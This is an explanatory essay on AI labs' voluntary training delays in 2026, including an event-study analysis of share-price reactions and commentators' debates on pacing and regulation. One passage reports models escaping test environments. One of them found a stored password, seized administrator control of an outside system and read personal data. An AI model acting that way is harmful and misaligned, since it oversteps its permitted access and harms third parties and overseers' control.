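In his November essay, Amodei calls for a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A qualified agency could extend the period, according to Freedom Bunker. The waiting period is one of Amodei's five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing the frontier more generally. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from liability for harm.

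Anthropic's own 14-day version is voluntary, and the company calls it "an experiment" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei argued that even this short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. On the day he published the proposal, OpenAI offered its own starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. Congress had passed neither proposal by early December.

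The two companies had earlier disagreed about how much power to give outsiders. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposed letting the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A plan that OpenAI had published eight days earlier would not let the evaluator block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out. But the power to block releases would not by itself stop a company from using a dangerous model in its own research, which is what the waiting period is for.

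The AI Futures Project argues that the US government could already require American companies to slow down, with almost no preparation. The simplest of its four options is a temporary ban on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. The ban would be easier to define than a waiting period but would stop far more work.

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, so they could gain on American ones during each wait. Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can restrict China's access to chips. Such a law would also be hard to enforce at home, because a regulator cannot easily tell which model a company's researchers are using. The regulator would need evaluators inside the company, or records that the company could not easily alter.

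Lawmakers would also have to decide what triggers the delay. Developers can update a model every few weeks without any new pretraining. A rule that covered only new base models would exclude most of these updates, while one that covered every update could leave capability researchers always using models two or three months old.

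## How share prices responded

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on 30 November 2026, the day the company announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model. In March, Meta's shares had fallen by more than 4% on the first trading day after the New York Times reported that the company's Avocado model was late. A share price reflects everything investors learn in a day, and on 30 November they learned a lot about Anthropic besides the delay. These two moves therefore don't show that investors reward delays for safety and punish delays for quality.

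### How an event study works

Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how a piece of news affected a share. They compare the share's actual return (its percentage change in price, plus any dividend) with the return they would have expected without the news. The difference is the abnormal return, the part of a share's move that the market's general move does not explain. The usual formula for the expected return is:

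expected return = α + β × market return

Beta (β) measures how strongly the share tends to move with the market. A share with a beta of 1.5 typically rises 1.5% when the market rises 1%. Alpha (α) is the share's average daily gain when the market doesn't move, and is usually close to zero. Researchers estimate both from past prices, often over 100 to 250 trading days ending shortly before the event, so that the event doesn't distort the estimates.

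In March 2025, for example, Apple postponed an improved version of its assistant Siri, and its shares fell by about 4.8% on the next trading day. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, fell by about 4% that day. Assuming a beta of 1, Apple's abnormal return was therefore only about −0.8%.

The researcher also has to choose an event window, the period over which to measure the return, which is often the day of the announcement or the three days around it. A longer window catches leaks and slow reactions but lets in more unrelated news, called confounding news. The formula cannot remove this news unless it moved the whole market. In a study of many companies, researchers can discard events with obvious confounding news, and unrelated good and bad news in the rest tends to average out, but neither is possible with one company on one day.

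An event study measures only the effect of surprises. If investors expected a delay, the share price already reflected it, so the announcement may have no effect even if the delay is very expensive.

### Anthropic's first week on the stock market

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and trading began the next day. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares for a record $81.3 billion. The banks that handled the sale then bought more shares, raising the total to $93.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*.

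The original 980 million shares were only about 6% of the company, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock’s $1.5T Debut Won’t Immediately Move The Needle*. With so few shares available, a rush of buyers or sellers can move the price a lot.

Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50 and briefly reached $115.10 before closing at $97.17, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*. At that close, investors who got shares at the $83 offer price were up 17%, while those who bought at the first trade were down 13%. Three trading days later, the shares closed below the offer price. Of the 12 largest American IPOs since 2008, only Uber and Facebook fell below their offer prices sooner, according to Ali (2026), in *ANT Falls Below Its $83 IPO Price in Its Fourth Session*.

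| Date | Close | Change | Other news that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | +17.1% from offer price | First day of trading |
| 20 November | $88.91 | −8.5% | Sharp fall in technology shares |
| 23 November | $87.65 | −1.4% | Rally after Nvidia reinstated its chief executive |
| 24 November | $81.91 | −6.5% | AI shares fell again |
| 25 November | $82.79 | +1.1% | Price touched $73.85 during the day |
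| 27 November | $91.88 | +11.0% | AI shares recovered |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% | Delay, index entry, encryption reports |
| 1 December | $110.76 | +4.0% | New ratings from analysts |
| 2 December | $111.78 | +0.9% | US agencies urged faster move to new encryption |
| 3 December | $121.04 | +8.3% | Markets reacted to technology companies' support for that advice |
| 4 December | $126.00 | +4.1% | Report that OpenAI had missed revenue targets |

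Anthropic's shares rose 11% on 27 November, before Amodei published his essay, so they were already recovering quickly when he announced the delay.

### The abnormal return on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, from $91.88 to $106.45. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% that day, according to Expansión's *Wall Street rebota con Anthropic y Nvidia, pero cierra noviembre en rojo* (2026). With an alpha of zero and a beta of 1, the abnormal return was 14.4%. It accounted for roughly $170 billion of the approximately $190 billion increase in the company's market value.

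Anthropic's true beta may well be higher than 1, because its shares seem to swing more than the market. A beta of 2 would give an abnormal return of 13%, and a beta of 3 would give 11.5%. The trading history is too short to estimate beta well. On 20 November, Anthropic fell about 1.7 times as much as the Nasdaq, and on 27 November it rose nearly five times as much. On 23 November it fell while the main American indexes had their best day since April 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. Even a beta of 4.75, the ratio on 27 November, leaves an abnormal return of about 9%, so the general rise in the market does not explain most of the jump.

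But a large abnormal return may still be ordinary for a very volatile share. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before 30 November, giving five daily changes in the closing price. These averaged −0.9%, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread around the average) of 7.7%. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. With five observations and this much variation, a one-day rise would have to exceed about 22% to meet that standard, so the 15.9% rise was not statistically significant.

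The short price history affects the result: if Anthropic's shares had been equally volatile for 250 days, the threshold would be about 15%, and the rise would just pass. The first week may also be a poor guide to later volatility, because investors were still working out what the company was worth. Peter Andersen, an investment manager quoted by The Straits Times, described the early fall as "real price discovery" after an offer that was probably too expensive.

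### Most of the gain came after the opening

Amodei seems to have published his essay before trading began. Anthropic's shares then opened at $96.71, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), or $96.62, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026). Either price is a little over 5% above Friday's close. Nolan put the early gain at about 7%. The shares rose another 10% between the opening and the close, so about two thirds of the day's gain in dollars came after the market opened.

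If investors reacted promptly to the delay, the opening price should have included most of its effect. An opening gain of 5% is much closer to an ordinary day for this share than a gain of 16%. The opening gain also included the effects of everything else that happened over the weekend.

However, the essay was more than 4,000 words long, and some investors may have needed hours to decide what they thought of it. It also covered Amodei's proposals for new laws and Anthropic's other safety measures. Even if investors reacted only to the essay, the share price would not show which part they liked.

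### What else happened that day

MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, added Anthropic to its global indexes as of the close on 30 November. Funds that copy an index have to buy the shares in it, often on the day a company joins. MSCI had confirmed the addition after Anthropic's first day of trading, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*, so other investors had more than a week to buy before the funds did. Joining an index doesn't guarantee a gain. In July, SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on that exchange, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

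The timing of the encryption reports better fits the rise during the day. Over the weekend, people in the AI industry had shared rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. During Monday's trading, Reuters reported that the company was about to announce a discovery about post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic was up 11% when Boursorama's *Les valeurs de cybersécurité s'envolent face aux nouvelles menaces de l'IA* covered the report.

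Computer security companies, none of which had just postponed a frontier model, give some idea of how strongly investors reacted to this news. Cloudflare closed 11.9% higher, Palo Alto Networks 10.1%, Zscaler 8.8% and CrowdStrike 8.3%, according to 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. If the news had lifted Anthropic by their average of about 10%, other factors would explain only about 6 points of its 16% gain. The comparison is rough because the security companies hoped to sell more protection, whereas the research mainly gave Anthropic's investors new evidence of how capable its models were.

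Investors also had a new revenue estimate from Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities. He estimated that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) could reach $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October, according to MarketBeat. The investment bank Baird began covering the company on the same day, with a buy recommendation and a $125 target price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*.

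AI shares in general were recovering from a sell-off that had contributed to the S&P 500's worst month since March. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks* describes gains across chipmakers and companies that rent out computing power. The Nasdaq rose 1.45%, which understates the recovery because the index includes many companies that have little to do with AI. An index of chipmakers rose 2.74%, and the chip company Micron rose 6.7%. Some buyers may also have thought Anthropic's shares were cheap, since they had traded well below their offer price three trading days earlier.

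Shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, rose 7.4%, but this is not a clear test of the delay because Alphabet is both a rival of Anthropic and one of its two largest shareholders. Its shares could have risen because investors expected it to win customers from Anthropic as Anthropic slowed down, or because its stake in Anthropic had become more valuable.

### What the rise can show about the delay

By 30 November, part of the delay was already public. Investors who had read about it in the October prospectus could account for it before they paid $83 a share. Amodei's essay added only details, such as the possibility of an extension.

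Anthropic had no listed shares at the time of the October disclosure, so an event study is impossible. The best substitute is prospective buyers' estimates of the company's value. These were as high as $2 trillion in early October, and $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion after the company briefed the buyers on its finances later that month, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The buyers lowered their estimates again after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November. Little of the decline can be attributed to the delay, because the buyers had also just learned that Anthropic's growth was slowing, but they did not raise their estimates when they heard about the delay.

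The commercial cost of a six-week delay is also far too small to see in this share price. In the earlier example, the delay cost Anthropic $850 million in sales. That is about 0.07% of the $1.23 trillion the company was worth on 27 November, or roughly a hundredth of the share's usual daily movement. Even a cost 20 times higher would be indistinguishable from normal daily changes.

The delay could have had a larger effect if it changed investors' views about Anthropic's future, such as whether it would keep its customers or avoid a disaster. But the delay would explain the whole abnormal return only if investors valued it at about $170 billion, roughly two years of revenue at the October rate. That seems very unlikely for a postponement that Anthropic had already partly disclosed.

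The share price might even have risen more without the delay. If the delay took 5% off Anthropic's value, the other news would have had to add about 19%, which is possible for a share that had risen 11% on the previous trading day without any comparable announcement. So the rise doesn't show whether investors liked or disliked the delay. They are unlikely to have considered it a disaster, though, because they were willing to pay much more for the company that evening than they had on Friday.

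Even a clear rise in the share price would have shown only that investors expected the delay to be profitable. Most of the harm from an AI accident would fall on people who own no Anthropic shares, so the price would not reliably indicate whether the delay made anyone safer.

### How analysts explained it

정 reports one popular explanation, that stronger safety measures had made Anthropic more trustworthy, but also mentions bargain hunting. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) suggests that putting safety before speed may leave a company in a better position with regulators. It calls this an interpretation rather than evidence, and adds that outsiders cannot tell which of the day's events moved the price. That caution seems right. The regulatory explanation is plausible, since Amodei was asking Congress for rules that Anthropic could already partly meet, but those rules could also slow the company's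 growth.

MarketBeat publishes short articles that software generates from financial data. On Monday morning it classified the delay as neutral news for Anthropic, because the extra safeguards could support trust. After the shares closed 15.9% higher, it classified the news as negative, because the delay could hold back new products. Both reasons are plausible, but they aren't based on the share price.

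### Into December

Anthropic's shares continued to rise, gaining 31.7% between 27 November and 3 December while the Nasdaq 100 gained 3.3%, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Surged This Week* (2026). Assuming a beta of 1, the abnormal return was about 28% over four trading days, with about half of it on Monday. The article attributes the rise to encryption research and favourable analyst coverage, and does not list the delay as a cause.

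Index funds were probably not the main cause of Monday's jump. If they had pushed the price up by needing a lot of shares at once, it would probably have fallen back after they finished buying. The price dipped before trading opened on Tuesday but closed 4% higher. This is weak evidence, because new buyers may have replaced the funds.

The next big rise came on Thursday, 3 December. On Wednesday evening, eight large technology companies, including Anthropic, had backed the US National Security Agency's call for operators of sensitive systems to adopt stronger encryption sooner, according to *Cybersecurity-Aktien* (2026). Portfolio's *Szárnyal az Anthropic a friss bejelentések után* (2026) reported that Jake Behan of the fund company Direxion said the encryption news had given the shares further momentum by showing what Claude could do, but that the broader rise had begun well before it.

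On Friday the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets. Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD fell by about 8%, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026). Anthropic's shares first fell to $111.52, then recovered to close at a record $126. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) attributes the recovery to investors who saw OpenAI's weakness as an opportunity for its largest rival. Anthropic's shares had gained 37% in a week, but its delay had almost nothing to do with the price changes after Monday.

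Share sales and index changes will also make price changes harder to interpret for the rest of December. On 15 December, existing shareholders may sell up to 303 million more shares, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026), and Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December. January may offer a better test. If Anthropic announces then that it is extending the delay, researchers will have about 40 days of prices from which to estimate the stock's beta and usual volatility, which is still a short history but much better than five daily changes. The test would be cleaner if there were no other important news that day.

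### Meta's fall in March

Meta's shares fell by more than 4% on 13 March 2026, their largest fall since 30 October 2025 (Asianet Newsable, 2026). Some of the fall probably reflected the wider market, since American stock futures were already slipping that morning because of the conflict between the United States and Iran (Asianet Newsable, 2026). Meta has traded since 2012, so its beta is much easier to estimate. If the market fell by 1% and Meta's beta was about 1.2, the abnormal return was around −3%.

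The Avocado report is the obvious explanation for the rest of the fall, but Meta's shares were down only 1% early that morning, when the report was already public. Investors either took time to react or had other reasons to sell later in the day.

Meta was worth about $1.6 trillion at the time, so the 4% fall took more than $60 billion off its value. A delay of a month or two could hardly have cost that much, because Meta earns most of its money from advertising. Some small investors on the discussion site Stocktwits said the delay would not affect earnings and called the fall an overreaction. But Avocado's poor test results were worse news than the delay, because they gave investors reason to doubt that Meta's enormous spending would produce a competitive model. Investors might have reacted similarly if Meta had released Avocado on time and outsiders had found the same weaknesses.

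The earlier report, in May 2025, that Meta was delaying Behemoth had a smaller effect. Meta's shares fell by about 2% that day, while the Nasdaq hardly moved.

### Larger falls without a delay

Meta's shares fell much further, by about 11%, on 30 October 2025, after it raised its spending plans and said that spending would grow by notably more in 2026. The Nasdaq fell by about 1.6%, so Meta's abnormal return was a little worse than −9%, assuming a beta of 1. Meta had not announced any delay. It had also reported a one-off, non-cash tax charge of almost $16 billion, which is another confounding factor.

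Meta's shares fell again after its July 2026 results. The Irish Times linked the fall to rising costs and disappointing revenue forecasts. Meta was not late with a model then either. It had released Muse Spark 1.1 earlier that month, and its models were catching up with rival models.

These falls suggest that investors worry more about whether Meta's spending will pay off than about when it releases models. A delay can add to that worry by postponing returns while spending continues, but investors also sold when models were on time.

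### What happened to other companies

An older study is a better guide than either company alone because it averages over many announcements. In 1997 Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal published *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, an event study of 101 announcements that a new product would be late. On average, the announcements reduced the companies' market value by 5.25%.

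Meta's fall in March was close to this average. A fall of average size would take about $64 billion off Anthropic's value. But the comparison is a poor one, because companies usually announce a delay when customers are expecting the product and something has gone wrong. Anthropic had given no launch date for its next model, had not started training it and was still selling its current ones. The average may also overstate the loss from a typical delay, because companies can leave minor delays unannounced.

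A deferral can also resemble an investment in research. In *Corporate Research and Development Expenditures and Share Value* (1990), Su Han Chan, John Martin and John Kensinger studied 95 announcements of higher research spending. The companies had an average abnormal share return of about 1.4% over two days, and the average was positive even when earnings were falling. High-technology companies gained on average, while low-technology ones lost.

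The study contradicts the common belief that investors always prefer profits now to research that pays off later. The fall in Meta's share price in October 2025 seems to conflict with this finding, but most of Meta's extra money was for data centres, and the sums were far larger relative to its profits than an ordinary increase in a research budget. Anthropic reassigned existing staff to safety work rather than announcing a larger budget, and that work may reduce risk but does not obviously lead to new products.

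Older research suggests the share price would fall by about 5% if investors saw the postponement as a late product, and rise by about 1% if they saw it as research spending. Individual companies varied a lot around these averages, but both averages are far below Anthropic's abnormal return of 14.4%. This is another reason to think other news caused most of the rise.

*Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), by Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang, found that after the launch of ChatGPT, shares in companies whose workers did tasks that AI could affect returned 0.4 percentage points more a day than shares in companies with less exposure. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, found that long-term bond yields typically fell after major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks.

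These studies show that investors pay attention to new models, but they cover companies that might use AI, or the whole economy, rather than the developers. A delay would also not necessarily have the opposite effect of a launch, because investors can try a launched model but have to guess about one they have not seen. A proper study of delays would need many more cases than the few so far at listed frontier developers.

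### Why Anthropic rose and Meta fell

Anthropic chose to wait, while Meta had to choose between waiting and releasing a model that was behind its rivals. This difference probably matters, because investors learn from a forced delay that the product is worse than they thought, which they need not conclude from a voluntary one. Amodei also announced Anthropic's delay himself and said that no incident had caused it, whereas investors heard about Avocado's delay from anonymous sources in a newspaper and may have wondered what else was wrong. These differences explain why Anthropic's shares might not fall, but not why they should rise by 14% more than the market.

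The companies' positions may matter too. Anthropic had strong models on sale and more demand than it could serve, so it had less to lose from a delay than a company trying to catch up. Its third-quarter revenue was also well above OpenAI's roughly $10 billion. But Google and OpenAI had overtaken it on Artificial Analysis's index. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also cites figures from Ramp, which tracks business spending, in which GPT-6 Astra took about 13% of companies' AI spending and Claude Fable about 8%. A company in that position could lose customers by waiting, and investors who thought so had a reason to sell.

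Chance alone could explain the contrast. If delays had no effect on share prices and each share were equally likely to rise or fall, two delays would still be followed by one rise and one fall half the time. The two companies also differed in many other ways, including their size, their main business and how long they had been listed, so two cases cannot show which difference mattered.

The forced delay is the most convincing explanation for Meta's fall, since Avocado's results were new and clearly bad. The other news and the volatility of a newly listed share better explain Anthropic's rise. A developer therefore has little reason to expect its shares to jump if it announces a delay for safety, and somewhat more reason to expect a fall if it announces that a model is late because it is not good enough.

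### OpenAI had no share price to move

OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled a release between August and October 2026. It would have been the most useful case, but it is a private company, so there was no daily share price to show how investors reacted to its pauses. According to Mint, it has filed confidentially for a stock market listing and does not plan to go public before 2027.

Private investors put a value on OpenAI when it raises money. The Paypers reported that it was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round, and that in October it had told investors its growth had accelerated since the launch of GPT-6 Astra. The pauses evidently did not stop it from seeking money on ambitious terms. But a company negotiates its valuation over weeks, based on many facts, so nobody can isolate the effect of an 11-day pause in training.

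Researchers could instead look at listed companies that depend on OpenAI. Microsoft owns a large stake in it, and Oracle rents it data centres. Both companies' shares fell on 4 December after the report about OpenAI's revenue, so investors sometimes sell their shares because of news about OpenAI. A pause of a few days would be much harder to detect in their prices, because both companies have large businesses of their own. OpenAI also announced its October restart three weeks late, so investors could not react to it when it happened.

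## How commentators judged the delays

Because share prices don't show why a company delayed a model, commentators have had to judge from the timing of the delays, the companies' interests and the little that outsiders can check. In August 2026, Siegler wrote that cynics would see OpenAI's and Anthropic's caution as an attempt to shut out competitors, a way to slow their spending before going public, or a sign that they had run out of computing power. Siegler added that the companies might simply dislike what they were seeing in their newest models.

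More than one of these explanations can be true. A company can delay a model for safety and still time the announcement to suit itself, and a delay made for selfish reasons can make people safer.

### Sincere and useful

When people first proposed a pause, in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought researchers could learn a great deal from the newest models about how AI goes wrong, so extra time had become useful.

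Amodei also expects good practices to spread. In what he calls a "race to the top", people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and other companies then adopt it to compete for recruits. If he is right, rivals should copy Anthropic's restraint, but so far they have been more willing to let evaluators in than to delay their models. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that after the September essay, Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Musk replied "Dario is right". But Google kept releasing models all autumn. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the day before Amodei announced the pretraining delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

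Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, considers Amodei "mostly honest", partly because he called for safety regulation long before he had the power to bring it about. Amodei's critics cite the same history against him. In May 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI czar, accused him of chasing headlines with the most sensational version of legitimate concerns, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Years of consistent warnings could reflect either sincerity or a good sales pitch, but they make it unlikely that Amodei invented his worries for the flotation.

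### Sincere but far too small

Lifland called Amodei's November essay a step in the right direction, but he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want a halt. They think a slowdown must last many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States probably cannot do it alone. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

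Commentators disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland doubts that this is enough. The November postponement is small by comparison. It lasts six weeks, about a ninth of a year, and the AI Futures Project forecasts a real gain of a few days. Constantin reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", but Amodei is comparing it with the gaps of a few months between American developers, not with the time that alignment needs. He also describes Anthropic's measures as first steps.

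Amodei rejects a halt. In November, he gave three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes developers can build AI safely, or of how he would notice if he were wrong. Mowshowitz also wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be good if every relevant party joined it. Amodei's answer would show whether he and Lifland disagree mostly about what governments can achieve (if he said yes) or about the danger itself (if he said no).

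Mowshowitz calls Amodei's position the "operational excellence" theory, meaning that careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

Both men could cite Anthropic's accidents. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. A set-up error had left the tests connected to the internet. One model found a stored password, took administrator control of an outside party's system and read someone's personal data. Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments.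 Better operations would have prevented this, as Amodei would expect. But a company that prides itself on being careful made the mistake, and developers will presumably make others when the models are more dangerous.

After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz had also concluded that Anthropic would slow its development only if the whole industry did. The November measures proved him partly wrong. He also noted that the company's business plan depends on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI models to build more capable successors) and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A waiting period slows this process, so Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to keep its own waiting period near 14 days, whatever it recommends to Congress.

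### Publicity for the flotation

Tech Trenches makes the fullest case that the delay was publicity. It notes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came near product launches and financing events. An essay about AI building itself, co-written by co-founder Jack Clark, came three days after the company filed confidentially to go public. Amodei's first essay on pacing came ten days before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, and his second came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Tech Trenches admits it has no proof that anyone planned this timing.

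The pattern is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had so many such events. Tech Trenches lists four between September and November: the release of Opus 5.5, the public prospectus, the release of the 5.2 models and the listing. Of the 91 days in those three months, 70 fell within 11 days of at least one of these events, so an essay published on a random day would have had about a 77% chance of looking suspiciously timed.

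Anthropic listed the delay among its risk factors and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, NDTV reported. A company that wanted to use the delay to sell shares would be expected to promote it before the sale. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic described the delay to investors as a risk and later to everyone else as safety leadership. That is a fair criticism of the presentation, but Anthropic had already sold its shares when it began calling the delay safety leadership.

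Anthropic still needed to repair its reputation. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, and that days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Publicity may well explain when Amodei published his essay and how he wrote it, but it is a weaker explanation for the decision to postpone pretraining, which Anthropic had made more than a month earlier.

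The explanation fits OpenAI even less. Its pauses drew attention to its models' break-ins, and the company took three weeks to announce the good news that training had resumed.

### A barrier to rivals

Sacks left his post as AI czar in May 2026 but still co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a strategy of "regulatory capture" (shaping regulation to suit itself) "based on fear-mongering". In August 2026, Freedom Bunker reports, he criticised a plan to test and approve models before release as a "DMV for AI", referring to the US offices where drivers queue for their licences.

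When Amodei asked for a coordinated slowdown in September, Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down without Washington's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." He wanted product liability, rather than a system of approvals, to keep developers in check (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

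This was a reasonable challenge, and both companies have partly met it. OpenAI had already stopped training in the summer without any new law, and Anthropic's November measures did not depend on what rivals did. Amodei replied that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but that liability alone cannot ensure safety; thezvi quotes this reply and agrees with it.

If Anthropic wanted to keep rivals out, it would likely ask for rules that burden them more than itself, and some of its proposals would do that. An embedded evaluator or a government test costs a small company about as much as a large one, so, as Tech Trenches argues, the expense would be harder on a developer still trying to reach the frontier than on one that has just raised $81 billion. But the 60 to 90 day waiting period would hold back whichever company was ahead, because it would apply to models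 with significantly greater capabilities.

A leaked draft bill, which Politico reported in October that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, is better evidence of what the company wanted in private. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to stop a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After the leak, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part about state law, and Amodei asked in a November essay for a federal law that would let states set stricter rules.

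The draft looks self-serving because its main benefit to Anthropic would have been protection from stricter state rules. Sacks describes it as a barrier to rivals, but a law that could stop a model only in extreme cases would do little to keep them out.

### Cover for a shortage of computing power

On 10 September 2026, about a week after launching Astra, OpenAI stopped taking new sign-ups and upgrades for its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. Its head of product, Thibault Sottiaux, said the plan strained OpenAI's systems the most, and that the company wanted to take the smallest step that would keep access broad. Osmonbekov (2026), in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*, adds that OpenAI had at first given Astra to only a handful of business customers so that it had time to add capacity. OpenAI ran short even though its computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about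 1.9 in 2025.

A chip shortage limited who could use a frontier model in 2026, but it is less clear that the shortage also caused the pauses in training. If it had, OpenAI should have stopped training when demand exceeded supply and used the chips to serve customers. Instead, in August it restarted its largest training run less than a week before the Astra launch. The September halt fits this explanation better, because it began ten days after the sign-ups stopped. But OpenAI halted training after a model reached the internet, and it spent the pause attacking its own systems and repairing them.

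OpenAI also had little reason to hide a shortage. It admitted the one in September, as it had in November 2023, when a shortage led it to stop new sign-ups to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan. It has not explained how it used its training chips during the 11 days, so outsiders cannot rule out that customers benefited.

The dates fit this explanation better in Anthropic's case. Anthropic had more demand than it could serve in the third quarter, and it expected SpaceX to finish delivering a large amount of computing power around December. A company short of chips might well have moved a big training run from November to January. However, Anthropic gave theft of the weights as the reason in its prospectus, where a false reason would carry legal risk. A chip shortage also wouldn't explain moving more than 100 engineers to security and alignment. It could still have made the decision easier, since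 postponing the run would free chips that were needed elsewhere.

The related suspicion that the companies wanted to save money has less support. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* notes that slower development could reduce the billions needed for training but might let rivals catch up. Anthropic owes most of its computing bills whether or not it trains anything, so a six-week delay would save it little.

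### An advantage for China

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, Trump dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and said the industry already had enough regulation. He urged companies to carry on so that the United States would keep its lead over China and, as Alberto quotes him, said "whoever wins AI wins". Sacks told CBS News that China would "race ahead" if American companies paused all development. This is compatible with his advice that worried companies should slow down by themselves, because if one American company waits, the others can keep going.

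The delays so far have been too short to test the warning properly, because each was shorter than the time by which Chinese models lag behind American ones. No Chinese developer overtook either company during the delays. The warning is much more serious for a halt of many years, which is why Lifland wants an international agreement.

Chinese critics object to the proposal for the opposite reason. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve "Washington's monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. This is partly right. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants any slowdown to keep the United States and its allies ahead, and that he supports measures against distillation and theft and restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.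 The Global Times also accused him of trying to exclude China from AI governance, but the third step of his plan is to seek coordination with China.

Which objection is stronger depends largely on whether the restrictions work. If they do, the United States can slow down and stay ahead, which gives China reason to complain. Trump and Sacks have a better case if the restrictions fail. The restrictions also create a problem for Lifland, because China may see a halt meant to show good faith as a trick if the United States is tightening its chip limits at the same time.

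Neither the US nor China has agreed to slow down, but they have begun to cooperate a little. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### Benefits denied

Some people oppose slowing down because it would deny the public the benefits of AI. A six-week delay will deny them very little, since Anthropic's current models remain available, as Rojas points out. A long halt could do much more harm. In the earlier example of a cure that saves 1,000 lives a week, postponing it by five years would lead to 260,000 deaths.

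Lifland could answer that reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives on average. The dispute is about whether a halt would reduce the risk by that much, or at all if another country continued development.

### Four tests of sincerity

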